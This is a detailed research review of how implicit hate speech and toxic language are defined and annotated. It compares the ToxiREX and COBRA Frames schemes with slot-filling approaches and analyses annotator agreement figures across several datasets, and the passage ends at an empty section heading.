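ElSherief and colleagues define threats as conveying a commitment to a target's pain, loss or violation of rights. In the mapping, threats and white grievances both have harm as their content, but they differ in subject and attitudes. The table also includes the part of the incitement category that covers calls for harm.

| | White grievance | Threat | Incitement to harm |
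|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The writer's group | The target | The target |
| Time | Any | Future | Future |
| Must involve a group | Yes | No | No |
| Writer believes it | Required | Required | Open |
| Writer wants it | Ruled out | Open | Required |
| Writer intends it | Ruled out | Required | Ruled out |
| Typical person believes or wants it | Ruled out | Open | Open |
| Expert believes it | Ruled out | Open | Open |

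If someone answered the post with "Soon your lives won't matter, and we'll see to it", the harm to the target would be much the same, but it would happen in the future, and the writer would be promising to cause it. An expert's agreement would be irrelevant.

The mapping does not always preserve the original labels. Schouten and colleagues treat the demand to evict Jews as incitement, because its writer expresses a wish and probably cannot carry it out. By the same reasoning, the sentence about ending non-white immigration would be incitement, although ElSherief and colleagues class it as a threat. Schouten and colleagues extended the original definition of incitement to cover such messages, and they do not present their mapping as definitive.

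### The case for defining hate by what a message conveys

Schouten and colleagues sort definitions of toxic language by whether they rely on a message's **cause**, **effect**, **form** or **meaning**. A definition based on cause might refer to a wish to silence a minority. Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google, uses effect when it defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. A definition of profanity relies on form, and a definition of threats usually relies on meaning, which is what the message conveys. Schouten and colleagues prefer definitions based on meaning and give four reasons.

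The first reason is that many definitions rely on other undefined terms, such as "insults" or "denigrating expressions", which annotators may understand differently. The schema only reduces this problem, since annotators still have to agree on what counts as negative or as harm.

Their second reason is feasibility. To infer why someone wrote a message or how readers will react, a classifier needs a model of other minds, and Schouten and colleagues doubt that language models have one. This premise has become weaker. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 passed a standard test of reasoning about false beliefs but sometimes failed altered versions. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internals of models that solve such tasks and finds general machinery for detecting a mismatch between a representation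 and the world, which the models also use for questions about inaccurate photographs. A model may therefore not need a special faculty for understanding minds to reason about a writer's beliefs.

A better argument against relying on intent is that the message often lacks the evidence needed to judge it, and a stronger model cannot fix that. But the schema still requires annotators to judge what the writer believes and wants, and to predict what a typical person and an expert would think. Their task is easier only because they judge the attitude the message expresses rather than the motive behind it.

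Schouten and colleagues also argue that a classifier trained to detect malicious intent does not explain why it inferred that intent. This is true, but a classifier that outputs "negative situation" does not explain its inference either. Separate traits do, however, let researchers see where an error occurred, for example if a model identifies the harm correctly but confuses a wish with a promise.

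The last reason is subjectivity. Readers usually have to interpret a message before they can guess its writer's intent, so Schouten and colleagues expect disagreement about intent to add to disagreement about meaning. But readers can disagree about meaning and still agree about intent. For example, three readers could each find a different insult in the remark about free food at a book club and still agree that the speaker meant to be rude. *ToxiREX*, the dataset that applies the schema, includes agreement figures for several traits but not for the attitudes, so it does not settle the question.

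The best definition also depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* includes harm and content among possible bases for a definition. A court judging incitement may need to consider both. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* describes a six-part United Nations test that covers context, speaker, intent, content, the extent of the expression and the likelihood of harm. Defining categories by meaning makes more sense for labelling posts, because annotators seldom know who wrote a post or what happened afterwards.

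### Is the schema workable?

Schouten and colleagues argue that most teams don't need to use the whole schema, in response to the objection that it is too complex to annotate. A team can define its categories in terms of the schema and then ask some annotators to confirm that a category's conditions are met. For example, an annotator who chose "threat" would have to confirm that the writer intends to harm a person or group.

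This check takes little effort, but annotators may say yes just to be consistent with their first answer. It also misses any threat that an annotator put in another category.

For *ToxiREX*, the same researchers tried the full version, with 25 questions per comment. Annotators who found a comment harmless skipped most of the questions. The others wrote one free-text sentence stating the main implication, then answered questions about its traits. The software combined their answers into a summary such as "An individual will have harm come to them", and annotators rated each attitude to that summary from "very low" to "very high". The researchers concluded that this was feasible but recommend the cheaper method for larger datasets.

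A harder objection is that some categories depend on motive. Schouten and colleagues accept this for men's condescending explanations to women. A man might explain a mortgage to a male friend in the same words without implying anything about either sex.

For categories that depend on motive or effect, one proposal is that researchers first find out which implications are typical of malicious writers and then use those patterns openly. This would help if malicious writers expressed different things from other people, but not when the wording is identical.

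### What would an expert believe?

Asking about an expert's beliefs brings disputed facts into the annotation. Schouten and colleagues reply that researchers can either ask annotators for their honest impression of what an expert would believe, which records the annotators' own views of the facts, or ask actual experts and impose their answer.

Both options need a claim that someone can check. Criminologists can assess whether a group commits more crime, but no expert can settle whether a culture is admirable. Even for the post about white lives, the answer depends on how the claim is worded. An expert would probably reject the claim that white people are the main victims of racism, but might accept that some white people experience prejudice.

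In the original mapping, a message can count as inferiority language whatever an expert would think of it. *ToxiREX*, from the same researchers, adds that a claim that a group has a positive quality or behaviour, such as higher intelligence, is toxic only if an expert would disbelieve it. This substantially changes the definition by making the truth of the claim a possible defence.

A small test on *ToxiREX* suggests that the question is also hard to answer consistently. The researchers compared ratings by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with human ratings of implications that both had described in nearly the same way. The model matched the human rating of the writer's belief in nine of 20 cases, but matched the rating of the expert's belief in only two of 17, and in seven of those 17 it was two steps away on the five-step scale. The test does not show whether the disagreement comes from a poor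 model or from real uncertainty about what experts think.

Still, the question can reveal a disagreement that a label alone would not. An annotator who believes that white people are the real victims of racism would presumably say that experts agree, and the post would then fail the test for white grievance.

### Slots taken from a moderation policy

Social media moderators usually avoid the question of truth by following written rules. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, built an annotation scheme from such rules. They point out that "Immigrants are parasites" breaks a typical policy but "Artists are parasites" does not, because professions are not protected. A classifier trained only on labelled posts would have to infer this distinction from them.

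They divided each rule into slots, which annotators fill with words from the post. The rule against dehumanisation has three:

| Slot | "Immigrants are parasites" | "Artists are parasites" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Immigrants | Artists |
| Protected characteristic | Immigrants | Empty |
| Dehumanising comparison | are parasites | are parasites |

A post is hateful if it fills every slot for at least one rule, unless the writer rejects the hateful opinion. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" fills every slot for derogation, but it also fills a slot for negative stance, which cancels the violation. These slots record much of the evaluative step. If a platform decided to protect professions, its moderators could see which slot to reconsider.

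Crowdworkers marked the slots in 3,535 posts that people had written to fool a classifier. In derogatory posts, their markings overlapped by 79% on average for the protected characteristic, but by only 46% for the derogatory opinion. An expert reviewed half the annotations and approved 93.5% of the opinions marked in derogatory posts. In some posts, annotators had marked different passages, both of which were derogatory.

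The researchers then trained a model to fill the slots and used a fixed rule to derive a verdict from them, so the slots determine the verdict rather than justify it afterwards. The model filled all the slots correctly for only 13.9% of the test posts. Its F1 score for separating hateful from non-hateful posts was 74.8%, compared with about 80% for RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier.

Two RoBERTa training runs had identical F1 scores but differed by almost 12 points on a test that used altered posts to expose reliance on superficial cues. The slot-filling model scored 45.8% on that test, slightly below RoBERTa's average of 49.2%, although some of the alterations also changed the correct answer.

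These results show little about implicit hate. The policy had a separate rule against implicit abuse, but Calabrese and colleagues merged those posts with the openly derogatory ones because they differed mainly in how explicitly the writer expressed the opinion. In one implicit example, the writer objects to being near a breastfeeding woman, and the slot for the negative opinion contains "can do it at home". These words help a moderator find the hostility, but the annotator does not have to state what they imply.

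Structured explanations seem to help moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that these explanations reduced professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them.

### Adding the speaker, the setting and the effect

Condescending explanations are difficult for Schouten and colleagues' schema because the same words can be insulting or harmless. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases by recording the speaker, the listener and the situation. "Your English is very good" is a compliment from a language teacher to a student, but can be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague.

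Each frame also has seven free-text explanations: the speaker's intent, the target group, the difference in power, the implied meaning, the target's emotional reaction, the longer-term lessons or harm, and the type of offence. So Zhou and colleagues include the causes and effects that Schouten and colleagues prefer to avoid.

The statements came from a dataset generated by a language model, and GPT-3.5 wrote the contexts and explanations for 32,582 frames. Three annotators checked the explanations in a sample of 567 frames. At least two of them considered 97% of the explanations likely, and all three considered 84% likely. These figures show that the explanations are plausible, but nobody compared the predicted reactions with those of real people in the listener's position.

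To test whether context matters, the team took statements that people had reported as subtle slights and gave each one a harmless and an offensive setting. For 172 statements, all three annotators agreed on both settings. A model given only the statement was right 50% of the time because it gave the same answer in both settings. A model of the same size that was also given the setting reached 66.5%, and a larger one reached 71.4%. GPT-3.5 reached 55.2% because it labeled nearly everything offensive.

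The settings in this test stated who was speaking to whom, which moderators often don't know. Zhou and colleagues also warn that labels such as "a white person" can encourage people to assume that all members of a group are alike. Frames are therefore more useful for explaining how context changes a meaning than for recording facts about ordinary posts.

### The premises that remain unrecorded

The post about white lives makes sense only if its writer takes "Black lives matter" to mean that *only* Black lives matter. This premise makes the slogan an attack on white people, and anyone who takes the slogan to mean that Black lives matter too will reject the premise.

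None of the schema's traits or the policy's slots records this premise. Annotators using the schema would record that white people suffer harm, that the writer believes this, and whether the implication comes from the wording or the conversation. These answers give the conclusion and the type of source, but not the writer's reasoning from one to the other. An explanation in a COBRA frame might mention how the writer understood the slogan, but the frame has no field specifically for this. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, by contrast, annotators divide a tweet into premises and a conclusion and write out the one that is missing.

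## How far annotators agree on implicit items

Published figures support only part of the common assumption among researchers that annotators agree less on implicit hate than on explicit hate. The assumption is reasonable, since a reader has to work out what an implicit message means before judging it. Annotators often disagree about whether an indirect message is hateful and which words make it so, but once they accept that a message is hateful, they can agree well on whether it is implicit.

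Two annotators might disagree about whether the post on lowering standards to hire more women is hateful. If both find it hateful, they might still disagree about whether the hate is explicit or implicit. If both call it implicit, one might think it insults women's ability and the other that it attacks people who support hiring quotas. A published agreement figure can measure any one of these disagreements or combine several.

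The table below groups the main figures by question. Two of the datasets are unusual selections of tweets. In *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding*, Saleh, Alhothali and Moria (2020) had crowdworkers label 1,999 tweets from white supremacist hashtags and accounts. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) relabelled 5,000 tweets that each combined text with an image.

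| Study | Question | Annotators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it hateful?** | | | |
| Gao and colleagues | Hateful or not | Two, after repeated discussion | Cohen's kappa 0.855 |
| *ParsHate* | Hateful or not | Three native speakers | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |
| Saleh and colleagues | White supremacist or not | Three crowdworkers | Cohen's kappa 0.11 |
| **Is it hateful, and how openly?** | | | |
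| ElSherief and colleagues | Explicit, implicit or not hate | Three crowdworkers per tweet | All three agreed on 45.6%; ICC 0.616 |
| Caselli and colleagues | Explicit, implicit or no abuse | Three of the researchers | Fleiss' kappa 0.61, then 0.86 after discussion |
| Saleh and colleagues | Explicit, implicit, other hate or neutral | Three crowdworkers | Cohen's kappa 0.07 |
| Botelho and colleagues | Overall figure for a scheme with hate, counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and neutral | Two trained annotators per tweet | Kappa 0.40 |
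| **Is the hate implicit?** | | | |
| Ocampo and colleagues | Explicit or implicit | Annotators trained in linguistics | Cohen's kappa 0.793 |
| *ParsHate* | Explicit or implicit | Three native speakers | Fleiss' kappa 0.51 |
| **What kind of hate is it, and where?** | | | |
| ElSherief and colleagues | Six types of implicit hate | Crowdworkers | Under 30% agreement |
| ElSherief and colleagues | Six types, other or not hate | Three trained assistants | Fleiss' kappa 0.61, later 0.55 |
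| *ParsHate* | Which characters justify the label | Three native speakers | Fleiss' kappa 0.64 for explicit hate, 0.44 for implicit |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Most of the agreement figures in the table are not comparable with one another. For example, the gap between ISHate (0.793) and *ParsHate* (0.51) does not show that ISHate's annotators were much better at telling implicit from explicit hate.

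One difference is which messages the question covers. Ocampo and colleagues asked about implicitness only for messages already judged hateful, so their figure leaves out every disagreement about whether a message is hateful. Suppose two annotators read 100 messages. They agree that 40 are hateful and 40 are not, and they disagree on the other 20. For 38 of the 40 hateful messages, they agree on whether the hate is implicit. If the question covers only those 40, they agree 95% of the time. If they label all 100 as "explicit", "implicit" or "not hateful", the same judgements give 78%.

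Rare categories also lower kappa. In *ParsHate*, 31% of the tweets are hateful, but only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit. To see how much this matters, suppose that each annotator independently gives the wrong answer for a fraction e of the tweets, whatever the question. Then

kappa = 1 − e(1 − e) / q(1 − q)

where q is the share of tweets that each annotator puts in the category, including mistakes. With an error rate of 7.5%, kappa is 0.69 for a category that covers 31% of the tweets, which matches the published figure for hate. For a category that covers 7%, it is only about 0.40.

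The published kappa for implicit hate, 0.51, is higher than that, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.51 does not show that annotators found implicitness harder to judge than hatefulness. If the 0.51 was calculated on all 10,000 tweets and not just the hateful ones, only about 2% of the tweets counted are implicit hate, and the same error rate would give a kappa of about 0.18.

The problem is worse in a random sample. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) presents 27,665 posts, each labelled by at least three annotators. Masud and colleagues later added implied meanings to the 404 implicit posts, about 1.5% of the total. With an error rate of 7.5%, kappa for a category that rare would be about 0.13.

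Filtering a sample can also change agreement. ElSherief and colleagues removed tweets containing slurs and profanities. Those tweets would presumably have been among the easiest to agree on, so removing them probably lowered agreement. Their removal also makes the 933 tweets that workers still labelled explicit a poor guide to agreement on ordinary explicit hate.

Finally, a team can agree on a definition that others would reject. Ocampo and colleagues took messages labelled implicit from the Implicit Hate Corpus. Their annotators were consistent with one another, yet they classed about half of these messages as explicit. Similarly, Caselli and colleagues applied their definition of abuse to 4,400 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled offensive, and judged 1,651 (38%) not abusive.

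### Implicit hate or no hate at all

When annotators disagree about implicit hate, they often disagree about whether a message is hateful at all, not about whether the hate is implicit or explicit. Yin and Zubiaga report in their review that annotators mainly confuse the implicit and neutral labels. Their evidence comes from one dataset, by Saleh and colleagues.

The crowdworkers who labelled that dataset chose between explicit white supremacy, implicit white supremacy, other hate speech and neutral. When Saleh and colleagues compared the workers in pairs, the most common conflict was between "implicit" and "neutral", which occurred on an average of 247 of the 1,999 tweets. In one of these tweets, the writer complains that immigration is "radically changing the demographic composition" of a country. Two workers labelled it implicit white supremacy, and one labelled it neutral.

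The definitions made this conflict likely. Implicit white supremacy meant hatred expressed indirectly, while "neutral" included tweets whose intention was too ambiguous to judge. A worker who suspected a hostile meaning but wasn't sure could reasonably have chosen either label. The number of conflicts also depends on how often workers used each label, because even people labeling at random would disagree most often over the labels they used most. "Implicit" was evidently a common choice, since removing the implicit tweets reduced the dataset to 1,010.

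Saleh and colleagues removed the implicit hate tweets to see whether they caused the low agreement. Kappa rose from 0.07 to 0.10, which they describe as much better, but 0.10 is still close to chance. The workers barely agreed even on the remaining tweets, which were explicit white supremacy, other hate speech or neutral, so implicit hate cannot have been the main cause.

Lenient selection of workers may have contributed to the low agreement. Saleh's team required workers to be in North America and to have an approval rate above 80% on earlier tasks, whereas ElSherief and colleagues also required theirs to pass a test on the definitions. When Saleh's team merged the four labels into two, white supremacist or not, kappa was 0.11. Yin and Zubiaga mistakenly give that figure for the four original labels.

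ElSherief and colleagues' Implicit Hate Corpus provides better evidence. Crowdworkers labeled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate. Research assistants then sorted these tweets into types and marked 756 of them (15%) as not hateful, leaving 4,153.

For most of those 756 tweets, one assistant overruled at least two crowdworkers, and the assistant may have been wrong. The assistants checked only the tweets labelled implicit, so the 15% does not indicate whether they would have overruled a smaller share of the explicit labels, or how many implicit messages the crowdworkers missed among the 13,291 tweets they labelled as not hateful.

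Caselli and colleagues had similar trouble separating implicit abuse from a merely negative attitude. One tweet sarcastically suggests that gun control should mean keeping firearms away from thieves and children. One annotator considered it implicit abuse, and the other two considered it not abusive. After discussion, those two agreed to label it implicit abuse. Annotators of *ParsHate* also disagreed about whether some sarcastic tweets were hateful or only critical.

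Annotators can agree well when they only have to choose between "implicit" and "explicit". Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.793 for this choice in a pilot study, after which two of the four annotators labelled the rest of the data. Most of the disagreements arose because implicitness overlapped with subtlety, which the annotators judged separately with a kappa of 0.730. In *ParsHate*, however, the boundary between implicit and explicit hate was a typical subject of the disagreements that annotators had to discuss.

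### Which words, and what they imply

The best evidence that annotators agree less on implicit hate than on explicit hate comes from the passages they highlighted in *ParsHate*, where character-level kappa was 0.64 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate. This comparison is fairer than most because both figures come from the same three annotators, task and statistic.

Kappa was lower for the implicit tweets than for the explicit ones, but not because highlighted characters were rarer in them. The highlighted passages make up 31% of the characters in implicit tweets and 17% in explicit ones. If the annotators were equally accurate on both, the more even split between marked and unmarked characters should have raised kappa for the implicit tweets.

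The gap does not necessarily mean that annotators understood the implicit tweets differently. Explicit passages were often short hateful expressions, while 57% of the implicit ones were clauses of several words. Two people can agree on what a clause implies and still disagree about where the relevant part begins. The comparison also includes only about 220 implicit tweets.

Implicit tweets also needed discussion after the majority vote more often than explicit ones (about 16% versus 6%). Some of the difference probably comes from the annotation scheme, because annotators also had to say which strategy an implicit tweet used, which gave them more to disagree about.

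Agreement varied a good deal between those strategies.

| Strategy in *ParsHate* | Share of implicit tweets | Cases with disagreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 38% | 0.43 |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Other indirect strategies | 16% | 22% | 0.58 |

Annotators disagreed most about references, mainly because they did not all recognise the same allusions. On the other indirect strategies, they agreed about as much as they did on which type of group a tweet attacked (0.60). Average agreement on implicit hate therefore depends heavily on how many allusions a dataset contains. The average in *ParsHate* is low partly because its tweets often refer to Iranian politics and history, and a dataset of sarcastic remarks might have a higher one.

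Agreement on the implied statement itself is harder to measure. An experiment by ElSherief and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the wording varied in the Implicit Hate Corpus, which has two annotations per message. They trained the language model GPT-2 to write implied statements and scored its output with BLEU, which measures shared wording. The average score was 75.3 against the closer human statement and 58.9 across both, so it must have been about 42.5 against the less similar one.

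If the two annotators had always written the same sentence, all three scores would be equal. The same calculation for the names of the target groups gives 83.9 for the closer name and about 38.7 for the other. Some of this difference is surely variation between terms such as "Mexicans" and "Mexican people". But annotators could also name different groups, and BLEU cannot distinguish a synonym from a different target.

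For the 18 properties of implicit messages in ISHate, there is no agreement to measure because one linguist marked them all.

### Higher agreement on implicit hate

Botelho and colleagues found that their annotators agreed more often when labelling implicit hate than explicit hate, the opposite of what most researchers would expect. This finding applies only to whether a tweet was implicitly hateful, not to which of four techniques it used, such as coded language or a claim presented as fact.

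They suggest two reasons. The first is that their codebook, the written definitions and examples for annotators, explained implicit hate at greater length than explicit hate because they expected it to be difficult. If that is why agreement was higher, some of other teams' trouble with implicit hate may come from inadequate instructions rather than from the messages.

The other possible reason is that slurs can be hard to judge. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves, and an annotator who knows little about the author may not be able to tell this from an attack. The annotation scheme had a separate category for reclaimed slurs, which contains 366 tweets, while about 680 tweets are labelled explicitly hateful. Annotators could therefore easily disagree about which of the two categories an explicit message belongs to. If the scheme counted every slur as hateful, they would agree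 more often on the same tweets, but they would mislabel the reclaimed slurs.

Implicit hate was also more common than explicit hate in this dataset (63% of the hateful tweets), and that alone could have raised agreement on it. Half of the tweets came from a search designed to find more hate, especially covert hate, so the proportions are weak evidence about tweets in general.

The result is still a counterexample to the claim that annotators always agree less on implicit hate, but it does not mean that they found implicit hate easy. The two annotators initially agreed on 29% of the hateful tweets and 69% of the neutral ones. These rates look especially low because they apparently count only tweets on which the annotators agreed about everything, including whether the hate was implicit and whether it came from the text, the image or both. Weighted by category size, the rates average 49%, which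 is consistent with the annotators disagreeing about at least one of these questions on 51% of tweets.

Gao and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.855, which is weaker evidence against the claim. Their two annotators discussed a detailed guideline, labelled tweets separately and repeated this several times. The definition covered explicit and implicit stereotypes, but the annotators only had to decide whether a tweet was hateful, so the figure doesn't show how well they agreed on tweets with implicit stereotypes.

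The sample may have made the task easier. A classifier had labelled all 1,000 tweets hateful with a confidence above 0.9, and about 79% of them actually were. The classifier had learned from a dataset that other researchers built partly by searching for slurs, so it probably found many tweets with familiar hateful wording. The definition also counted tweets that merely discussed or paraphrased hate speech, so annotators did not have to decide whether a writer endorsed a stereotype or was only repeating it.

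### What training and codebooks can change

Annotation of the six types in the Implicit Hate Corpus suggests that training can improve agreement a great deal. Crowdworkers agreed less than 30% of the time in three batches of about 200 tweets. ElSherief and colleagues' research assistants resolved their disagreements after each pilot batch, then reached a kappa of 0.61 on the next 150 tweets.

The assistants' final labels allow a rough conversion of their kappa to a percentage, for comparison with the crowdworkers' figure. If the assistants had labelled at random, using each category as often as it appears in those labels, they would have agreed about 22% of the time, so a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to about 69% agreement. If the crowdworkers' figure is also the agreement between pairs of people, the crowdworkers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

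Training may not explain all of the improvement, since the assistants were also different people. Halfway through the remaining tweets, a second test on 150 tweets gave a kappa of 0.55. With so few tweets, the small drop could easily be due to chance.

The difference between crowdworkers and researchers is smaller for the broader choice between explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. The unanimous and two-to-one votes in the Implicit Hate Corpus imply that an average pair of crowdworkers agreed on about 62% of the tweets. With three labels, chance agreement is at least one third, so Fleiss' kappa was at most 0.43. If the workers used each label about as often as it appears in the final dataset, kappa was about 0.16.

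Caselli and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.61 on a similar question before discussing their disagreements. The comparison is rough because they wrote the guidelines themselves and tested them on different tweets.

Botelho and colleagues took their tweets from an existing collection whose labels had a kappa of 0.15. Their annotators, who had labelled online hate before and trained for at least four weeks, reached a kappa of 0.40. The new annotation scheme and the selection of tweets may explain some of the increase. A kappa of 0.40 is still well below the 0.69 for hate in *ParsHate*, whose annotators prepared with a trial run of 250 tweets. Long training does not guarantee high agreement, particularly when annotators have to interpret an image and its text together.

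One annotator can also affect the result of a small test. Caselli and colleagues used 100 tweets. Two of the three annotators agreed on 88, but the third agreed with one of them on only 67 and with the other on only 70. All three agreed on 63. They therefore split two to one on 36 tweets, and on 25 of those the third annotator disagreed with the other two. With a different third annotator, the kappa of 0.61 could have been much higher or lower.

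After discussing their disagreements, the three annotators labelled the same 100 tweets again and reached an agreement of 0.86. They may have learned to apply the guidelines more consistently, but they may also have remembered their decisions about particular tweets. A test on new tweets, like the one ElSherief and colleagues gave their assistants, would have shown how much of the improvement carried over.

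## Whether disagreement is error or a second valid reading

A reader of a Maltese news site commented on a report about a Nigerian rape victim who was trying to bring one of her children to Malta. The reader asked the authorities to "allow this woman to unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The comment may be a plea to let the daughter come, or a suggestion to deport the mother. Assimakopoulos and colleagues, who collected it, give it as an example of genuine ambiguity. If one annotator labels it hostile and another labels it supportive, neither has made a mistake.

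Two annotators can label the same message differently because one misread the instructions or because the message has two valid readings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator's reason for it is invalid, such as carelessness or a misunderstanding of the instructions. It attributes other differences to ambiguity in the task or to people's differing views. Kappa and alpha count both kinds as disagreement, and later users of a dataset that stores only labels cannot tell them apart. The ToxiREX team went back to its annotators to find out which disagreements were errors.

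### Reddit threads in six languages

*ToxiREX* applies Schouten and colleagues' schema to Reddit comments in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch. The comments come from discussions of 15 events between 2020 and 2023, including the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The researchers cut each discussion into chains of replies, usually about five comments long, so that annotators could read each comment with the ones before it. They used only the chains that GPT-4o had flagged as toxic, about 10% of the total. GPT-4o also annotated the 125,000 training comments, and people annotated a test set of just under 3,000.

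Three people annotated each test comment. Experts annotated the English and Dutch comments, and trained students annotated those in the other languages. Annotators first judged whether the comment might come across as toxic or negative, whether it was counter-speech, whether only its rude words made it toxic, and whether it had a toxic implication. Only those who found an implication wrote down the main one and answered the schema's questions about it.

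| Question | Average Fleiss' kappa | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Might the comment be toxic? | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Is it toxic only because of rude words? | 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Who is the implication about? | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.81 |
| Is it about a situation, a quality or behaviour? | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| Is it sarcastic? | 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.46 |
| Is it positive or negative? | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.29 |
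| Does it involve a stereotype? | 0.03 | −0.33 to 0.35 |

The last five rows cover only comments in which all three annotators found a toxic implication. There were 205 of these across the six languages and only 19 in Turkish, which helps explain the wide ranges.

Kappa for positive or negative content is low partly because the statistic corrects for chance agreement. In Turkish, 115 of the 121 recorded answers were "negative". Two people answering at random at those rates would agree about 91% of the time, so a pair who agreed on 90% of comments would have a kappa slightly below zero. This explanation works less well for the choice between situation, quality and behaviour, where the answers were more evenly spread.

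The design also makes disagreement likely. Two annotators might both notice that a comment insults refugees and accuses another user of lying, but disagree about which is the main insult. Most of their later answers could then differ, even though they understood the comment the same way.

Expertise made no obvious difference to agreement. The experts' kappas on whether a comment might be toxic were 0.35 and 0.32, while the students' ranged from 0.32 to 0.60. The groups read different comments in different languages, so the comparison is rough.

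### Five kinds of disagreement

To find out what lay behind the low figures, the researchers examined 47 English comments and sorted the disagreements into five kinds.

An **error** is a mistake that an annotator corrects on a second look. Marking a plain accusation as positive would be one.

A **conditional** disagreement follows from an earlier one. For a comment about police violence at a Belgian protest, one annotator recorded that the police behaved badly compared with the protesters. The other two recorded no comparison, so they had no reason to answer the next question, which asked who was on the other side of the comparison.

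**Orthogonal** answers differ but are all correct. One commenter writes that President Erdoğan has abandoned secularism in Turkey and wonders whether the earthquake there was a punishment from God. The three annotators recorded harm to Muslim Turks, bad behaviour by Erdoğan and bad behaviour by his government. They accepted all three answers.

In a **subjective** disagreement, annotators interpret the comment differently but accept the other interpretations as defensible. For a comment attacking the Republican Party over the Capitol riot, different annotators named the target as far-right Republicans who support Trump, the party itself, or Republicans in general.

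**Disjunct** disagreements fit none of the other kinds, usually because one annotator rejected another's interpretation. In one example, a commenter equates Antifa, a left-wing movement, with the far-right Proud Boys and suggests letting them fight in one jail cell. One annotator recorded harm to Antifa compared with the Proud Boys, another recorded harm to both, and the third recorded bad behaviour by both.

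The difference between orthogonal and subjective is hard to see in these examples. The three Republican targets overlap more than the three subjects in the comment about Erdoğan, yet only the Erdoğan subjects count as fully compatible. The categories seem to depend on whether the annotators were willing to accept one another's answers, not on how much those answers differed.

The table gives the results for five of the questions and for the whole proposition. It leaves out conditional disagreements and puts a disagreement with several causes in the rightmost column that applies.

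| | Same answer | Error | Orthogonal | Subjective | Disjunct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the implication is about | 68% | 6% | 11% | 13% | 2% |
| Which group | 47% | 2% | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Positive or negative | 55% | 21% | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Situation, quality or behaviour | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Past, present or future | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole proposition | 4% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 22% |

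Exact matches ranged from 34% to 82% across the questions. After the researchers corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the rate was at least 72% for every question. Errors accounted for almost half of the disagreements about whether an implication was positive or negative, but for few of those about time, where most of the differing answers were compatible.

The last row is less encouraging, since all three annotators recorded the same proposition for only two of the 47 comments. Counting corrections and compatible answers as agreement raises the share to 43%. For more than a fifth of the comments, at least part of the disagreement was disjunct. The researchers emphasise the results for single questions when they conclude that the data are of high quality, but someone who wants to know what a comment implies needs the whole proposition.

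### What the 47 comments leave out

These comments are 9% of the English test set, and the researchers chose them because all three annotators gave the same answers to the first four questions. The analysis therefore leaves out every comment that one annotator found toxic and another found harmless. In other datasets, implicit messages often cause that kind of disagreement.

The annotators also judged their own disagreements while looking at one another's answers. People can easily think of a justification for a colleague's answer once they have seen it, and they find it awkward to call it wrong. A stricter test would have outsiders review the real answers mixed with answers written for other comments, and count how many of each they accepted. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much of the 72% is due to generous reviewing rather than good annotation.

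The analysis still shows that the low kappas overstate how much the annotators disagreed about these comments. Some pairs of answers, such as those about Erdoğan and his government, are plainly compatible, but kappa counts them as disagreements.

### The argument for keeping every answer

Many researchers now argue that disagreement is information and that datasets should keep each annotator's answer. The argument has four premises.

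1. Some messages allow more than one reasonable interpretation or verdict.
2. Careful annotators will therefore sometimes disagree without anyone making a mistake.
3. The pattern of their answers tells later users something about the message or its readers.
4. Those users need this information, and a single label removes it.

The Maltese comment establishes the first premise. The second premise is true of some disagreements, but how much it matters depends on how many of the others are mistakes.

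The clearest evidence of mistakes comes from *Digital Guardians* (2025), which uses reader comments from German newspapers. Four people who already knew the guidelines relabelled 91 comments. All four agreed that the stored label was wrong in five cases (5%). They agreed on a label for only 51 comments and disagreed on the other 40. Each also marked between 18 and 45 comments as lacking the context needed for a judgement, so they disagreed about when they had enough information.

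*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. Its classifier's predictions differed from the stored labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts from HateXplain. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. For example, some posts labelled "normal" insulted people for their identity, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target.

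When Eilertsen and colleagues removed 335 posts on which the classifier and the label disagreed, the classifier's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Removing such posts always raises accuracy, so the increase is not evidence that the labels were bad. The two reviewers did not check posts on which the classifier and the label agreed, and the team accepts that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements. HateXplain's crowdworkers split on about half of all posts. If the reviewers sided with an outvoted worker, the result would look the same as if they had corrected an error.

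Correcting errors also requires a standard that annotators apply consistently. For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators relabelled hate speech data using the United Nations definition and written criteria for three labels. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.52, compared with 0.68 for political stance data and 0.71 for sentiment data.

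### Disagreement over meaning and over severity

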